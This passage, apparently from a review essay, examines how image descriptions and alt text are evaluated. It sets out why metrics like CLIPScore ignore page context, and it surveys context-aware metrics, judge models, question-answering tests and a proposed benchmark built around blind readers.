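| Correlation with ratings of alt text on Twitter | 0.484 | BERT-S, 0.15 |
| Choosing the news caption that people chose | 65% | METEOR, 93% |

The first three results are impressive for a metric that needs no references, though RefCLIPScore did better on all three. To check that CLIP had not simply memorised the test images, the researchers gathered 250 personal photographs that had never been online and chose the more accurate of two machine captions for each. CLIPScore agreed with the majority choice for 86% of the photographs, while the researchers themselves agreed 93% of the time. In the survey by Berger and colleagues, MPNetScore did slightly better than CLIPScore on Flickr8K-Expert, but it needs references.

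These tests mostly measure accuracy. On Flickr8K-Expert, the highest rating meant that a caption described the image without errors. CLIPScore did much worse when both captions were accurate. Given one human caption of the right image and one of a different image, it chose correctly 99.3% of the time. With two correct human captions, it matched people's choice 56.5% of the time, compared with 65.1% for CIDEr. That comparison favours CIDEr, since the judges saw a reference text instead of the image, but 56.5% is still close to the 50% expected from guessing.

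Nobody had written references for the Twitter images, so the reference-based metrics had to use the text of the tweet, which explains most of CLIPScore's lead. The raters were experts on alt text, but all were sighted and had to guess how useful each text would be to a blind reader.

CLIPScore failed most clearly on news captions. For each photograph, 20 people chose which of two machine captions was closer to the newspaper's own. For a photograph of a room, CLIPScore gave the higher score to "The dining room at Elle Decor". People preferred a caption that mentioned the Junior League of New York, because the newspaper had printed the photograph to show a home on that organisation's tour, which nothing visible in the room reveals. Since the judges compared the captions with the newspaper's text, the test favoured metrics that used the same text. Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues advise against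 referenceless metrics for news captions.

CLIPScore also favoured literal texts when people did not. The researchers compared ordinary captions with lively comments that people had written in an assigned personality, such as "dramatic" or "sympathetic". People found the comments more engaging 65% of the time, but CLIPScore scored the ordinary caption higher 80% of the time.

The survey *Image Captioning Evaluation in the Age of Multimodal LLMs* (2025) found that metrics like CLIPScore are more robust to changes in caption length than metrics that compare a caption with short COCO-style references.

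### Why a score from image and text alone must sometimes be wrong

Better training could probably fix some of these weaknesses, but one limit would remain however good the model became. Kreiss, Bennett and colleagues point out that a metric given only an image and a description must give the pair the same score in every context, even when the scores should differ.

Let f(i, d) be a metric's score for image i and description d, and let q(i, d, k) be the rating that readers give the same description in context k. Suppose that readers rate the description differently in contexts k₁ and k₂. The metric doesn't take context as an input, so it gives the same score in both and must be wrong in at least one.

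Suppose readers rate the gazebo description 5 out of 5 in the article on gazebos and 2 in the article on sculpture.

| Metric's score | Error in the gazebo article | Error in the sculpture article | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 3.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

Any score between the ratings of 2 and 5 has a total error of 3, because moving closer to one rating means moving away from the other by the same amount. A score outside this range has a larger total error. Rescaling the metric doesn't help, since the rescaled score is still one number.

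A metric's errors on single images do not necessarily average out, even when the metric is only used to rank systems. Suppose readers rate a description of the sculpture 2 in the gazebo article and 5 in the sculpture article, the opposite of the gazebo description's ratings, and the metric gives both descriptions 3.5. System A writes the gazebo description for both pages, and readers rate it 5 and 2. System B writes the right description for each page and gets 5 both times. Readers' average is 3.5 for A and 5 for B, but the metric gives both systems 3.5, and would still do so with more images of the same kind.

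The argument proves that there is an error, but the error may be small. If the two ratings were 5 and 4.8, a score of 4.9 would be off by only 0.1, too little to notice. In a catalogue where every picture appears on the same kind of page, context may hardly vary. The size of the error depends on how much readers' ratings change between contexts. The Wikipedia experiment did not measure this directly, but the strong effect of relevance on its ratings suggests that the change would be considerable.

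### CLIPScore and blind readers' ratings

Kreiss, Bennett and colleagues used the ratings from their Wikipedia experiment to test how CLIPScore performs when descriptions have a context. They first checked whether it scored true descriptions higher than false ones. The average score was 0.73 for descriptions paired with the right images and 0.43 when they shuffled the descriptions so that each went with a random image.

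They then compared the scores with readers' ratings of the 68 descriptions. CLIPScore's correlation with overall ratings was 0.075 for BLV participants and 0.139 for sighted participants who had seen the image, and no correlation with either group's ratings was statistically significant. So CLIPScore separated descriptions that fitted the image from those that did not, but it gave almost no indication of which of the fitting ones readers found useful. CLIPScore may have done better on the Twitter ratings because that collection included many poor machine-written texts, so accuracy made more of a difference.

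Part of the reason is that CLIPScore, unlike the BLV ratings, did not correlate with the length of the text. The researchers also tested SPURTS, a referenceless metric that ignores the image and scores only the style of the text. Its scores correlated with the BLV ratings, but mainly because both rose with length. Length alone explained 15.2% of the variation in the ratings, and adding SPURTS raised this only to 16.6%.

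CLIPScore is even less suitable for accompanying captions, which exist to add information. Kreiss, Bennett and colleagues calculated it for the Wikipedia alt text and captions that people had rated for *Concadia*. Its correlation with ratings of how well the text helped someone imagine the picture was 0.47 for alt text and 0.32 for captions. Its correlation with ratings of how much they learned from the text was 0.10 for alt text and 0.14 for captions. This is consistent with its failure on news captions.

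### Adding the article to the score

The simplest way round the limit is to give the metric the context as well. Kreiss, Bennett and colleagues embedded the text of the article with CLIP and changed the formula so that a description would score well if it resembled the article and also captured what the image adds to the article. In the HTML version of their paper, the formula is:

score = d̄ · c + d · (ī − c̄)

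Here d, i and c are the embeddings of the description, the image and the context, and a bar means that the vector has been divided by its length, so that its new length is 1. The bars are over single vectors only, and there is none over the difference ī − c̄. This matters, because if all three embeddings have length 1 to begin with, the formula becomes:

d · c + d · i − d · c = d · i

The context cancels out, leaving the ordinary cosine between description and image. If the embeddings keep their original lengths, the context still affects the score, but by an amount that depends on the difference between the lengths of c and d, which has no obvious connection with relevance.

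The formula works as intended if one also divides the difference by its length:

score = d · c + d · (i − c) / |i − c|

For vectors of length 1, |i − c| = √(2 − 2(i · c)). If the cosine between the image and each article is 0.2, then |i − c| is 1.26 and the score is about 0.79 (d · i) + 0.21 (d · c), so the image counts for roughly four times as much as the article. Suppose the gazebo description has a cosine of 0.30 with the photograph, 0.8 with the gazebo article and 0.5 with the sculpture article. It then scores 0.40 on the gazebo page and 0.34 on the sculpture page. The formula gives the same image and text two different scores, so the argument above no longer rules it out.

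The researchers must have used a different calculation from the one that cancels, because theirs changed the results. The correlation with BLV participants' overall ratings rose from 0.075 to 0.201, and with the ratings of sighted participants who had seen the image it rose from 0.139 to 0.331. The improvement for BLV participants is small. With 68 descriptions, 0.201 is below the correlation of about 0.24 needed for statistical significance at the usual 5% level, and it corresponds to about 4% of the variation in ratings.

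CLIP's design also limits any such formula. It crops images to the centre and cuts off texts after 77 tokens, which are words or parts of words. A typical description in this experiment fits within this limit, but an article's opening paragraph often does not, so the metric may leave out the part of the context that explains why the image is there.

### Ten checks on metrics that receive the context

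*ContextRef* (Kreiss, Zelikman and colleagues, 2023) is a more demanding test. It uses 204 images from Wikipedia, each with its alt text and its context, including the start of the article, the surrounding section and the caption. People rated the alt text before and after seeing the image. The researchers excluded 190 of the 358 participants for failing an attention check and kept 768 sets of ratings.

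They tested two kinds of metric. Similarity metrics, such as CLIPScore and its version with context, compare embeddings. Likelihood metrics use a vision-language model. The model receives the context, the image and the words "High quality, accessible, image description:", and the score is the probability it assigns to the alt text as a continuation, averaged over the tokens. Nearly all the metrics had correlations of about 0.4 with the overall ratings people gave after seeing the image.

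The second part of *ContextRef* has ten checks. Each one changes an example in a way that should make the description worse, so a good metric should give it a lower score. The table shows the percentage of test examples where each metric lowered the score, before and after the researchers trained it on the checks and the human ratings. "CLIP" is a version of CLIPScore with context, and "Frozen" is a likelihood metric based on the language model GPT-2.

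| Change to the example | CLIP before | CLIP after | Frozen before | Frozen after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description of another image | 100.0 | 100.0 | 66.7 | 69.2 |
| Context of another image | 43.9 | 48.8 | 58.5 | 65.9 |
| Words in random order | 67.6 | 91.9 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Names and dates replaced | 76.2 | 81.0 | 85.7 | 85.7 |
| Wrong colour, clothing or age | 89.3 | 89.3 | 71.4 | 75.0 |
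| Random object added to the image | 100.0 | 100.0 | 53.7 | 53.7 |
| Second half rewritten by GPT-2 | 78.1 | 90.2 | 61.0 | 63.4 |
| Extra sentence by GPT-2 | 65.9 | 100.0 | 2.4 | 9.8 |
| Irrelevant sentence added | 80.5 | 100.0 | 2.4 | 19.5 |
| Whole description repeated | 65.9 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Frozen's score rose every time a description appeared twice, because the second copy of a sentence is easy for the model to predict after the first, and predictable words raise the average.

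CLIP had the opposite pattern. Training made it reliable on repetition and irrelevant sentences, but it stayed poor on context. The test set was about a fifth of the 204 examples, and the two percentages for shuffled contexts match 18 and 20 out of 41, so training improved the result by only two examples. A metric that changed its score at random would have lowered it for about half of the 41. Training also reduced the correlation with human ratings from 0.36 to 0.30.

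A correlation of about 0.4 did not reveal this because each of the 204 descriptions appeared in only one context, the article it came from. The impossibility argument needs the same image and description in two contexts. Without such cases, no pair of image and text had two different ratings, so a metric that ignored context could in principle match every rating perfectly. The original CLIPScore, which does not take the article as input, did about as well on the ratings as the versions that do. Much of the variation in the ratings came from other things, such as length and whether the alt text merely repeated the caption. Factual errors also affected the ratings, at least those from people who had seen the image.

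The check on shuffled contexts is rather crude. A photograph of a church is out of place in an article about elephants however well it is described, so a metric could pass by detecting that the image and the article don't belong together. A harder check would use the photograph of the park, which suits both the article on gazebos and the article on sculpture but needs a different description in each. A metric that fails the shuffled check would probably fail this one too, but passing the shuffled check would not be strong evidence that it can judge descriptions in context.

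All these results come from old models (CLIP is from 2021 and GPT-2 from 2019). A current vision-language model would presumably do better on many of the checks, such as noticing a repeated sentence. But the limit on metrics that receive only an image and a text is logical, so it applies to newer models too.

### Teaching CLIP to prefer replacing descriptions

Another approach is to build the purpose of the text into the metric. *Updating CLIP to Prefer Descriptions Over Captions* (Zur, Kreiss and colleagues, 2024) uses Concadia, a dataset of Wikipedia images with their alt text and captions. The original CLIP scored the alt text above the caption for 49.4% of the images, which is about chance. The researchers then trained CLIP further to score an image's alt text above its caption, which raised the figure to about 90%.

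This can damage CLIP's other abilities. When the training changed all of the model's weights, its score on CIFAR100, an image classification test, fell from 61.5% to 30.9% on average. When the researchers kept the original weights and trained only a small addition to them, the score fell to 55.6%.

They then compared the new scores with the BLV ratings from the Wikipedia experiment. The table gives the correlations for the original CLIPScore, the version with context, and the retrained CLIP with the small addition. The last column covers how well a description avoids irrelevant detail.

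| Metric | Overall | Imagining the image | Relevance | Avoiding irrelevant detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| CLIPScore with context | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| Retrained CLIP | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.23 | −0.01 |

By overall ratings, fixing the purpose helped more than adding the article. This makes sense because the descriptions were all meant to replace an image, and the original CLIP had no preference for such texts. But the retrained model did not improve on irrelevant detail. Zur and colleagues explain that their training ignored the context, and judging whether a detail is irrelevant requires knowing what the page is about.

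The retrained metric still receives only an image and a text, so it gives the gazebo description the same score in both articles. Its higher correlation doesn't contradict this because, as in *ContextRef*, the readers rated each description only in the article it was written for.

A metric designed for a particular purpose also reflects someone's idea of that purpose. Zur and colleagues measured how single words affected the score of a description of a photograph of Jimi Hendrix playing the guitar. His name raised the overall score because it fits the picture, but it lowered the part of the score that separates alt text from captions. Wikipedia's editors usually put names in captions, and the model learned this pattern. Blind readers of news sites, however, want to know who is in the picture, so a metric trained on Wikipedia could penalise descriptions for including the names they need.

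Training separate metrics for separate purposes, such as one on alt text from news sites and another on alt text from shops, would reduce this problem. That may be good enough for a shop whose product pages are all similar. For an encyclopedia or a newspaper, where each article covers a different subject, the metric would still need the article as input.

### Metrics since 2025

Many evaluators still use CLIPScore, partly because it is fast. *Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics* (2026) timed several metrics on 1,800 image-text pairs. CLIPScore took 5.4 minutes, while GPT-5 as a judge model took 329 minutes. Researchers are also still developing new referenceless metrics, such as *BEiTScore* (2026), which is meant to be efficient. Any of these metrics that takes only an image and a caption as input has the same limit, however well it measures accuracy.

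CLIPScore has even been used to score captions that depend on an article. The news captioning system by Nguyen and colleagues competed in a challenge whose overall score included both CLIPScore and CIDEr. On the public test images, the system had a CLIPScore of 0.748, compared with 0.6634 for Gemma with access to the article. This suggests that its captions fit the photographs better, but not that they report the event correctly, which is the reason for using the article. Its captions are also 300 to 350 words long, so unless the organisers used a version of CLIP that accepts longer texts, the score reflects only about the first 60 words. With the article, Gemma scored higher than Qwen on CLIPScore (0.6634 against 0.5855) but lower on CIDEr.

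Some newer metrics do take context as input. *Region-Level Context-Aware Multimodal Understanding* (2025) introduces RCIDScore for images in which particular objects come with written information, as when a text gives facts about someone in the picture. RCIDScore needs no reference description. It has three measures of how a description uses this information:

- coverage, which is the share of objects with written information whose information the description mentions
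- accuracy, which depends on how many objects have their information stated correctly
- consistency, which concerns whether the information fits what is visible

RCIDScore combines coverage with a version of CLIPScore that accepts longer texts. If a photograph comes with written information about four people and the description uses it for three of them, coverage is 3/4. Because the same photograph and description can score differently when the written information changes, the impossibility argument does not apply to RCIDScore.

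But coverage rewards a description for mentioning everything in the context, even though many readers need only part of it. If a photograph comes with notes on the gazebo's architect, the sculptor and the park's opening hours, a description that includes all three has full coverage in both articles. RCIDScore measures whether a description uses the information it was given, while readers in the Wikipedia experiment cared whether the information was relevant to the page.

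Datasets have begun to include context too. *SciFigQual-Bench* (2026) is much larger than *ContextRef*, with 7,609 figures from 1,144 scientific papers, each with its caption and the passages of the paper that discuss it. People read those passages in full and scored 6,308 of the figures on five dimensions. The passages matter because a figure that looks clear in isolation may not support what the text says about it. But the benchmark links each figure only to the paper it comes from, so a metric that ignored the passages could still correlate well with the scores, as the original CLIPScore did on *ContextRef*.

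An evaluator needs at least two contexts per image to detect a metric that ignores context. For the park photograph, the evaluator could score the gazebo description and the sculpture description in both articles. The metric passes if the gazebo description scores higher in the first article and the sculpture description scores higher in the second. CLIPScore gives each description the same score in both articles, so it would fail this test for every photograph.

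## Judge models, rubrics and tests of usefulness

A judge model could pass the two-article test that CLIPScore fails, because its prompt can include the article as well as the photograph and the description. The prompt usually contains a rubric, a written list of criteria for a good description. Other recent evaluations replace the rubric with a task, such as answering questions from the description alone. All these methods depend on an idea of what a description is for, though their designers seldom state it.

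### Judge models and the CapArena votes

Cheng and colleagues checked how often automatic graders agreed with the human votes in CapArena, which took 142 seconds each on average. They gave each judge model the image, the two descriptions and a rubric similar to the annotators' guidelines. For a metric such as METEOR, the description with the higher score won, and a small difference counted as a tie.

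| Grader | Same verdict as the human vote | Correlation with people's ranking of the models |
|---|---|---|
| A second annotator | 68.3% | |
| GPT-4o as judge | 62.8% | 0.930 |
| GPT-4o, also given a human description | 62.7% | 0.943 |
| Rule that the longer text wins | 58.5% | 0.710 |
| METEOR | 57.6% | 0.785 |
| CLIPScore | 32.5% | −0.574 |

On single pairs, GPT-4o was only about four points better than always picking the longer text. It was much better at ranking models because its mistakes were less one-sided. Errors in both directions mostly cancel out over thousands of votes, but a rule that favours length helps the same wordy models every time. On average, a model's win rate according to METEOR differed from its win rate among people by 8.2 points, compared with 4.4 for GPT-4o.

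This is good evidence that a judge model can stand in for these particular annotators, which means its scores also reflect their idea of a good description. The annotators decided for themselves which aspects of the image were important. The guidelines suggested that they imagine a visually impaired person asking for a description, and that they consider what picture the text brings to mind. A blind reader and someone trying to recreate the picture could want different texts, and none of the annotators had a visual impairment.

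CapArena can't show whether a judge model would change its verdict for a different page or reader, because neither the annotators nor the judges were told the page or reader. The two-article test would show this, but people would also have to vote on the descriptions for each page, since a judge could reverse its choice just because one description repeats a word from the article's title.

### A scorer for walking directions

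Kim and colleagues interviewed blind pedestrians and then built VL-GUIDE-S, an automatic scorer that accounts for the reader's purpose. It takes a photograph, a request such as entering a particular shop, and an answer to the request. Kim and colleagues argue that an ordinary caption can be judged right or wrong from the image alone, but that the quality of an answer also depends on the request.

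They trained the scorer in two stages:

1. They added a small component to an existing vision-language model and trained the whole to predict one overall human rating for an image and a text.
2. They froze the model and fitted a simple formula, ŷ = Wz + b, to its internal representation z. The result ŷ is a list of predicted scores, and W and b are the numbers that the fitting determines.

VL-GUIDE-S scores descriptions on the qualities that sighted people rated for the KAIST researchers, such as safety and conciseness. It is fast because it outputs numbers directly instead of writing out a verdict. A judge model that writes its verdicts took 90 hours to score 14,000 descriptions, while VL-GUIDE-S took about two hours, a 97.8% reduction.

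Separate scores show whether an answer failed because it was unsafe or because it was too long. But blind people's preferences influenced the scorer only indirectly, through the choice of dimensions and the format of the answers. GPT-4o mini rated the items for the second stage of training, about 1,570 in all, and sighted people rated the test set. One part of the test was fairly easy because it paired good answers written by people with model answers rated below 2.5 out of 5.

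The reported results don't show whether the scorer uses the request, since every answer in the dataset was written for the request it was paired with. Kim and colleagues could test this by scoring directions to the pharmacy against a request to reach a bus stop. They acknowledge that the scorer ignores differences between readers, such as whether someone walks with a cane or a guide dog.

### Answering questions from the description

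A more concrete way to measure usefulness is to see what someone can do with the text. In CaptionQA, by Yang and colleagues, a VLM describes an image without knowing the questions. A language model that never sees the image then answers multiple-choice questions from the description. The benchmark has 33,027 questions about 657 images, about 50 each, covering everyday photographs, documents, online shops and scenes for robots.

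The score for each question is:

- 1 for a correct answer
- 0 for a wrong answer
- 1/K + 0.05 for "Cannot answer from the caption", where K is the number of other options

With four options, admitting ignorance earns 0.30, more than the 0.25 a guess earns on average. A description that leaves something out therefore does better than one that misleads the reader. But the scoring has no penalty for length, so an extra true detail can only help.

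The results show how much information a description can lose. GPT-5 answered about 98% of the questions correctly from the images, but scored about nine percentage points lower from its own descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the much smaller LLaVA-OneVision-7B were 1.1 points apart when answering from the images, but 17.2 points apart when the answers had to come from their descriptions.

On CaptionQA, descriptions averaging 317 words scored about 34 points higher than those averaging 21, but going from 317 to 471 words added only 0.35 points. The descriptions in the Wikipedia experiment averaged about 25 words, so good alt text would probably score badly on CaptionQA. A low score would be fair for a system that stores text in place of photographs and must be ready for any question, but not for alt text meant for a reader of one article.

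Yang and colleagues also tried giving the models a list of the kinds of information the questions covered. Scores fell in 23 of 25 categories, because the models tended to fill in the list like a form. Listing topics in the prompt evidently works less well than explaining what the reader wants to do.

The score also depends on who chose the questions. For CaptionQA, GPT-5 drafted the lists of useful information, human experts revised them, and three OpenAI models wrote the questions. A program then merged near-duplicates, so a question every reader would ask counts no more than one hardly anyone would ask.

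For the park photograph with the gazebo and the sculpture, the mix of questions can decide which description ranks higher. Suppose the gazebo description answers 80% of questions about the gazebo and 10% of those about the sculpture, and the sculpture description does the reverse. If 70% of the questions are about the gazebo, the gazebo description scores 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.59 and the sculpture description scores 0.31. If 70% are about the sculpture, the scores swap.

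People who describe an image and people who ask about it tend to focus on different things. *VQA* (2015), which introduced an early dataset of questions about images, found that people answered far fewer questions correctly when they were given a human-written caption instead of the image. The nouns, verbs and adjectives in the captions also differed significantly from those in the questions and answers.

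Question tests have nevertheless become a common way to compare captioning systems. *Momentum-Coupled Rubric Adaptation for Detailed Image Captioning* (2026) uses CaptionQA together with four sets of questions about charts, documents, text in images and visual perception. A good score across these tests suggests that a system's descriptions are versatile. To test whether a description suits a particular group of readers, evaluators need questions from those readers, like the ones blind photographers asked in the study by Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues.

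### Descriptions written for an exam question

*BLUEX Revisited* (2025) compares image descriptions written with and without knowledge of the question. Its 1,422 questions come from the entrance exams of two leading Brazilian universities, and 610 of them include images. GPT-4o described every image in Portuguese twice, once from the image alone and once from the image, the question and its answer options. Eighteen language models then took the exam with the descriptions in place of the images.

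| Model taking the exam | No description | Written from the image alone | Written with the question in view |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 66.8% | 74.1% | 73.9% |
| GPT-4o | 68.3% | 72.9% | 71.8% |
| Sabia-3 | 61.6% | 69.5% | 70.1% |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 54.7% | 55.8% | 56.8% |

The percentages show how many questions with images were answered correctly. Descriptions written with the question in view were on average half as long as those written without it, and about as useful. Eight of the nine smallest models did slightly better with the shorter descriptions, perhaps because these contained less irrelevant detail.

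This clearly shows that a writer who knows the purpose can leave things out with little loss. The size of the effect on accuracy is harder to judge, because the models could answer many questions without any description. DeepSeek-V3 gained only about seven points from either kind of description, which leaves little room for a difference between them. Each exam question also has one right answer, and the writer saw the options, whereas someone writing alt text for an article has to guess what readers will ask.

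### Rebuilding the image

Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *A Reconstruction-Based Framework for Caption Evaluation Beyond Reference Captions*, start from the idea that a description succeeds if its reader can imagine the scene. A generated picture will never match the original pixel for pixel, so they compare what each picture lets a model do:

1. An image generator draws a picture from the description C.
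2. A judge model answers questions about the new picture and does other tasks with it, such as locating an object.
3. The description's score is the judge's average performance over n collections of tasks.

The score is (1/n) Σᵢ J(f(C), Dᵢ), where f(C) is the generated picture, Dᵢ is one collection of tasks and J is the judge's performance on those tasks.

The judge averaged 52.27 over ten collections when it saw the original images. It averaged 43.74 when it saw pictures generated from descriptions written by Qwen3-VL-32B, a recent model, and 20.78 when a 2015 captioning system wrote the descriptions. On general questions, the best descriptions came within five points of the original images. On tasks that involved reading text in the image, the gap was about 20 points, though the image generator may have caused part of it by drawing the text badly.

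Tests that rebuild the image favour exhaustive descriptions more strongly than question tests do. If a description omits the sculpture, the generator will probably draw a park without one, and every question about the sculpture will then get a wrong answer. The generator also has to invent whatever the text leaves out, such as the colour of the gazebo's roof, so each omission can produce a false detail. Facts from outside the picture, such as the sculptor's name, usually don't help it draw anything, so a sentence that would be ideal in the article on sculpture scores badly.

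The results are consistent with this. On a smaller question set that Tang and colleagues built to save time, LLaVA-1.6-7B, which writes detailed descriptions, scored 59.77 and BLIP, which writes short ones, scored 48.59. When a model answered questions directly from the text, without the drawing step, BLIP was slightly ahead, by 59.56 to 58.22. The evidence is tentative because the paper's discussion of the second test reverses the order shown in its table.

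Tang and colleagues acknowledge that they have not measured whether their scores agree with human judgments of descriptions. A simplified picture can also be easier for the judge than the original, which would reward descriptions that leave things out. The method seems best suited to producing training data for image generators, where a description is meant to let a machine draw the picture.

### Singling out the image

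To measure specificity, Kapur and colleagues took 5,000 COCO photographs, spread evenly over the 80 object categories, and gave each one four descriptions. For each description, they calculated the CLIPScore with its own photograph and with a contrast set of the 4,999 others, then ranked the photographs by score. If the description's own photograph ranks 1, no other photograph scored higher.

| Description | Source | Average rank of the right photograph |
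|---|---|---|
| Original | One caption by a COCO worker | 26.8 |
| Verbose | GPT-4o mini's wordier version of that caption, with nothing added | 34.2 |
| Composite | GPT-4o mini's combination of all five COCO captions | 12.2 |
| Model's own | GPT-4o mini's description of the photograph | 7.9 |

One original caption reads "There are three girls playing a video game together." Most of the extra words in the verbose version are in phrases like "in the current situation", while the composite adds that the girls are young, sit next to each other and use a Nintendo Wii. The composites were still more specific than the verbose texts when the researchers controlled for length. Longer texts tended to be more specific only among the original human captions.

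The researchers tested whether people share this preference by showing 30 participants 30 photographs each, with two descriptions per photograph, and asking which description they would rather receive if they could not see the image. Participants preferred composites to verbose texts of matching length and to the originals. In a parallel study that asked which text was more specific, people again chose the composites. The two sets of choices were significantly but weakly correlated (r = 0.21).

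The preference is probably real, but the instructions encouraged it. Because raters often use length as a shortcut, the researchers asked participants to consider that a long description might contain less information than a short one. Participants could also see the photographs, so the study measured what people expect to want from a description. It did not specify a page or purpose for the descriptions.

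In the same experiment, asking GPT-4o mini to be as concise as possible made its descriptions shorter and slightly more specific. Descriptions written under a 200-character limit were less specific than these, even at matching lengths. Asking for concision seems to let the model select the important details, while a hard limit may cut off useful ones.

The measure's main limits, most of which Kapur and colleagues discuss themselves, are:

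- It depends on the contrast set. If green walls are rarer than double toilets in COCO, "a bathroom with a green wall" will count as more specific than "a bathroom with two toilet seats", whatever is true of real bathrooms.
- It inherits CLIP's weaknesses, including trouble with spatial relations and its limit on text length, which forced the researchers to leave out longer descriptions.
- It is reliable for averages over a dataset, where the order of the four types stayed the same even with contrast sets of three images, but not for judging one description.
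- An invented detail can occasionally make a text look more specific. When the researchers put a false detail into 37 accurate composites, the average rank worsened from 17.1 to 30.9, so the measure usually penalises such errors.
- It ignores relevance. A red roof in the background may single out a photograph better than the person in the foreground.

The last limit matters most here. In a contrast set of gazebos, mentioning the sculpture would probably single out the park photograph, and in a set of sculptures, mentioning the gazebo would. Specificity would then reward the detail that each article needs least. Specificity is a good check on padding, but an evaluator must still judge separately whether the details are the right ones.

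### Learning preferences from social media posts

Preference data can also teach a model to write for a context. For *MCM-DPO*, Fu, Huang and colleagues (2025) collected images from Twitter and Pinterest, along with each post's text and the alt text its author wrote. They adapted direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse examples. In simplified form, training reduces −log σ(r(better) − r(worse)), where r is the model's implied score for an example and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. This quantity shrinks as the better example's score rises relative to the worse one's.

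The worse example can differ from the better one in its alt text, image or post, or in any combination of these. The most interesting pairs have the same image and alt text, but the better example has the right post and the worse one has a post from elsewhere in the dataset. Training on these pairs pushes the model to take the post into account. The shuffled contexts in ContextRef similarly test whether a metric takes context into account.

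On Pinterest images, the full method reached a CIDEr score of 208.0, compared with 157.7 for ordinary preference training. Removing the pairs that differed in two of the three elements lowered the score to 194.7, and also removing the pairs that differed only in the post lowered it to 163.5. In a human comparison, people preferred the full method's alt text 39% of the time and the ordinary method's 10%.

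The gain from context looks substantial, but most of the evidence for it is overlap with the alt text that users wrote. Fu and colleagues treat that text as the preferred answer. They used Gemini to generate worse alternatives and kept only those that were clearly inferior in accuracy and coherence. Training on these pairs therefore teaches a model to avoid bad alt text, but gives it little guidance on choosing between two accurate versions. Only 0.68% of the Pinterest posts had usable alt text, so the people who wrote it were unusual. The researchers also replaced people's names with a placeholder, although blind users of social networks want to know who is in a photograph.

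### A test item for the gazebo photograph

A better test would state the purpose of the description in each item and give the same information to the model, the readers and the judge. The park photograph could be used for two items. The details in the table are only examples. A real benchmark would choose the details by asking blind readers of each article what they wanted to know.

| Field | Item 1 | Item 2 |
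|---|---|---|
| Context | Article on sculpture, with the section around the image | Article on gazebos, with the section around the image |
| Reader | Blind adult who uses a screen reader and doesn't know the park | The same |
| Purpose | Replace the image for someone reading the article | The same |
| Frame of reference | The viewer's, unless the text names another | The same |
| Required details | There is a sculpture; it is on a pedestal; it stands in a park | There is a gazebo; it is open; it has six sides; its roof is domed |
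| Optional details | The gazebo behind the sculpture | The sculpture in front of the gazebo |

Many texts could get full marks on Item 1, including "A sculpture on a pedestal in a park" and "In a park, a sculpture stands on a pedestal in front of a gazebo". A judge model would check the required details one by one and list any false statements separately, without comparing the wording to a reference.

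Whether the sculpture is "in front of a gazebo" depends on the frame of reference. If the gazebo's entrance is on the far side, the sculpture is in front of the gazebo from the viewer's position but behind it relative to the entrance. Under the rule in the table, "in front of a gazebo" is correct as it stands, and so is "behind the gazebo, seen from its entrance".

Suppose three systems take the test. System A writes "A freestanding, open, hexagonal gazebo with a dome-like roof" for both pages. System B writes a different short description for each page. System C writes the same 140-word description for both, which mentions the sculpture after 60 words about the gazebo and the trees.

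| System | Required details, sculpture page | Required details, gazebo page | Words before the sculpture, sculpture page |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 of 3 | 4 of 4 | never mentioned |
| B | 3 of 3 | 4 of 4 | 1 |
| C | 3 of 3 | 4 of 4 | 60 |

Scoring the pages separately shows that A always describes the gazebo. The details alone do not distinguish B from C, so the report should also include how long each description takes to hear. Readers have to judge whether 60 words is too long, and some of them like detail.

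The two items also supply the two-article test for the judge itself, which the evaluator should run before relying on its verdicts.

### The cost, and the case for scores without context

Such a benchmark would take more work to build than a set of photographs and captions. If it had 100 photographs with two pages each, and five readers each spent five minutes on each of the 200 items, the reading would take about 83 hours. That is feasible, since CapArena's 6,522 votes took about 257 hours. Recruiting readers would probably be harder, because they have to be blind, and studies with blind participants have often been small. Someone would also have to find photographs that each suit two different pages.

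Reporting scores by context makes them less precise. If a system passes about half of 200 items, the margin of error is about plus or minus 7 percentage points. Splitting those items into four contexts of 50 raises it to about 14 points for each context, so a benchmark would need four times as many items to give each context the original precision. Running the test on a new model would be cheap by comparison, since a judge model does the grading. CapArena's automated version costs about $4 per model for 600 images.

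A score without context is a fair way to compare how often models make false statements about images. In one of Cheng and colleagues' examples, a model described a clock as showing about 1:53 when the time was about 1:07, which is an error wherever the image appears. Every benchmark should count such errors, since this doesn't require specifying a reader or purpose.

The objection is much weaker for scores that also penalise omissions, since a model may see something and not mention it. In CaptionQA, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 90.1 when asked for a very long description and 54.5 when asked for a very short one, although its vision was the same both times. Asking a model direct questions while it can see the image is a better test of perception, because the model doesn't have to guess what to mention.

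Context may matter little for ranking models if those that recognize image content most accurately also adapt their descriptions best to the page. A pilot could test this by scoring ten models with and without context on the same photographs. If the two rankings agreed, the score without context would be good enough for choosing a model, but the sculpture article's editors would still need the score with context to know whether its alt text was useful to their readers.
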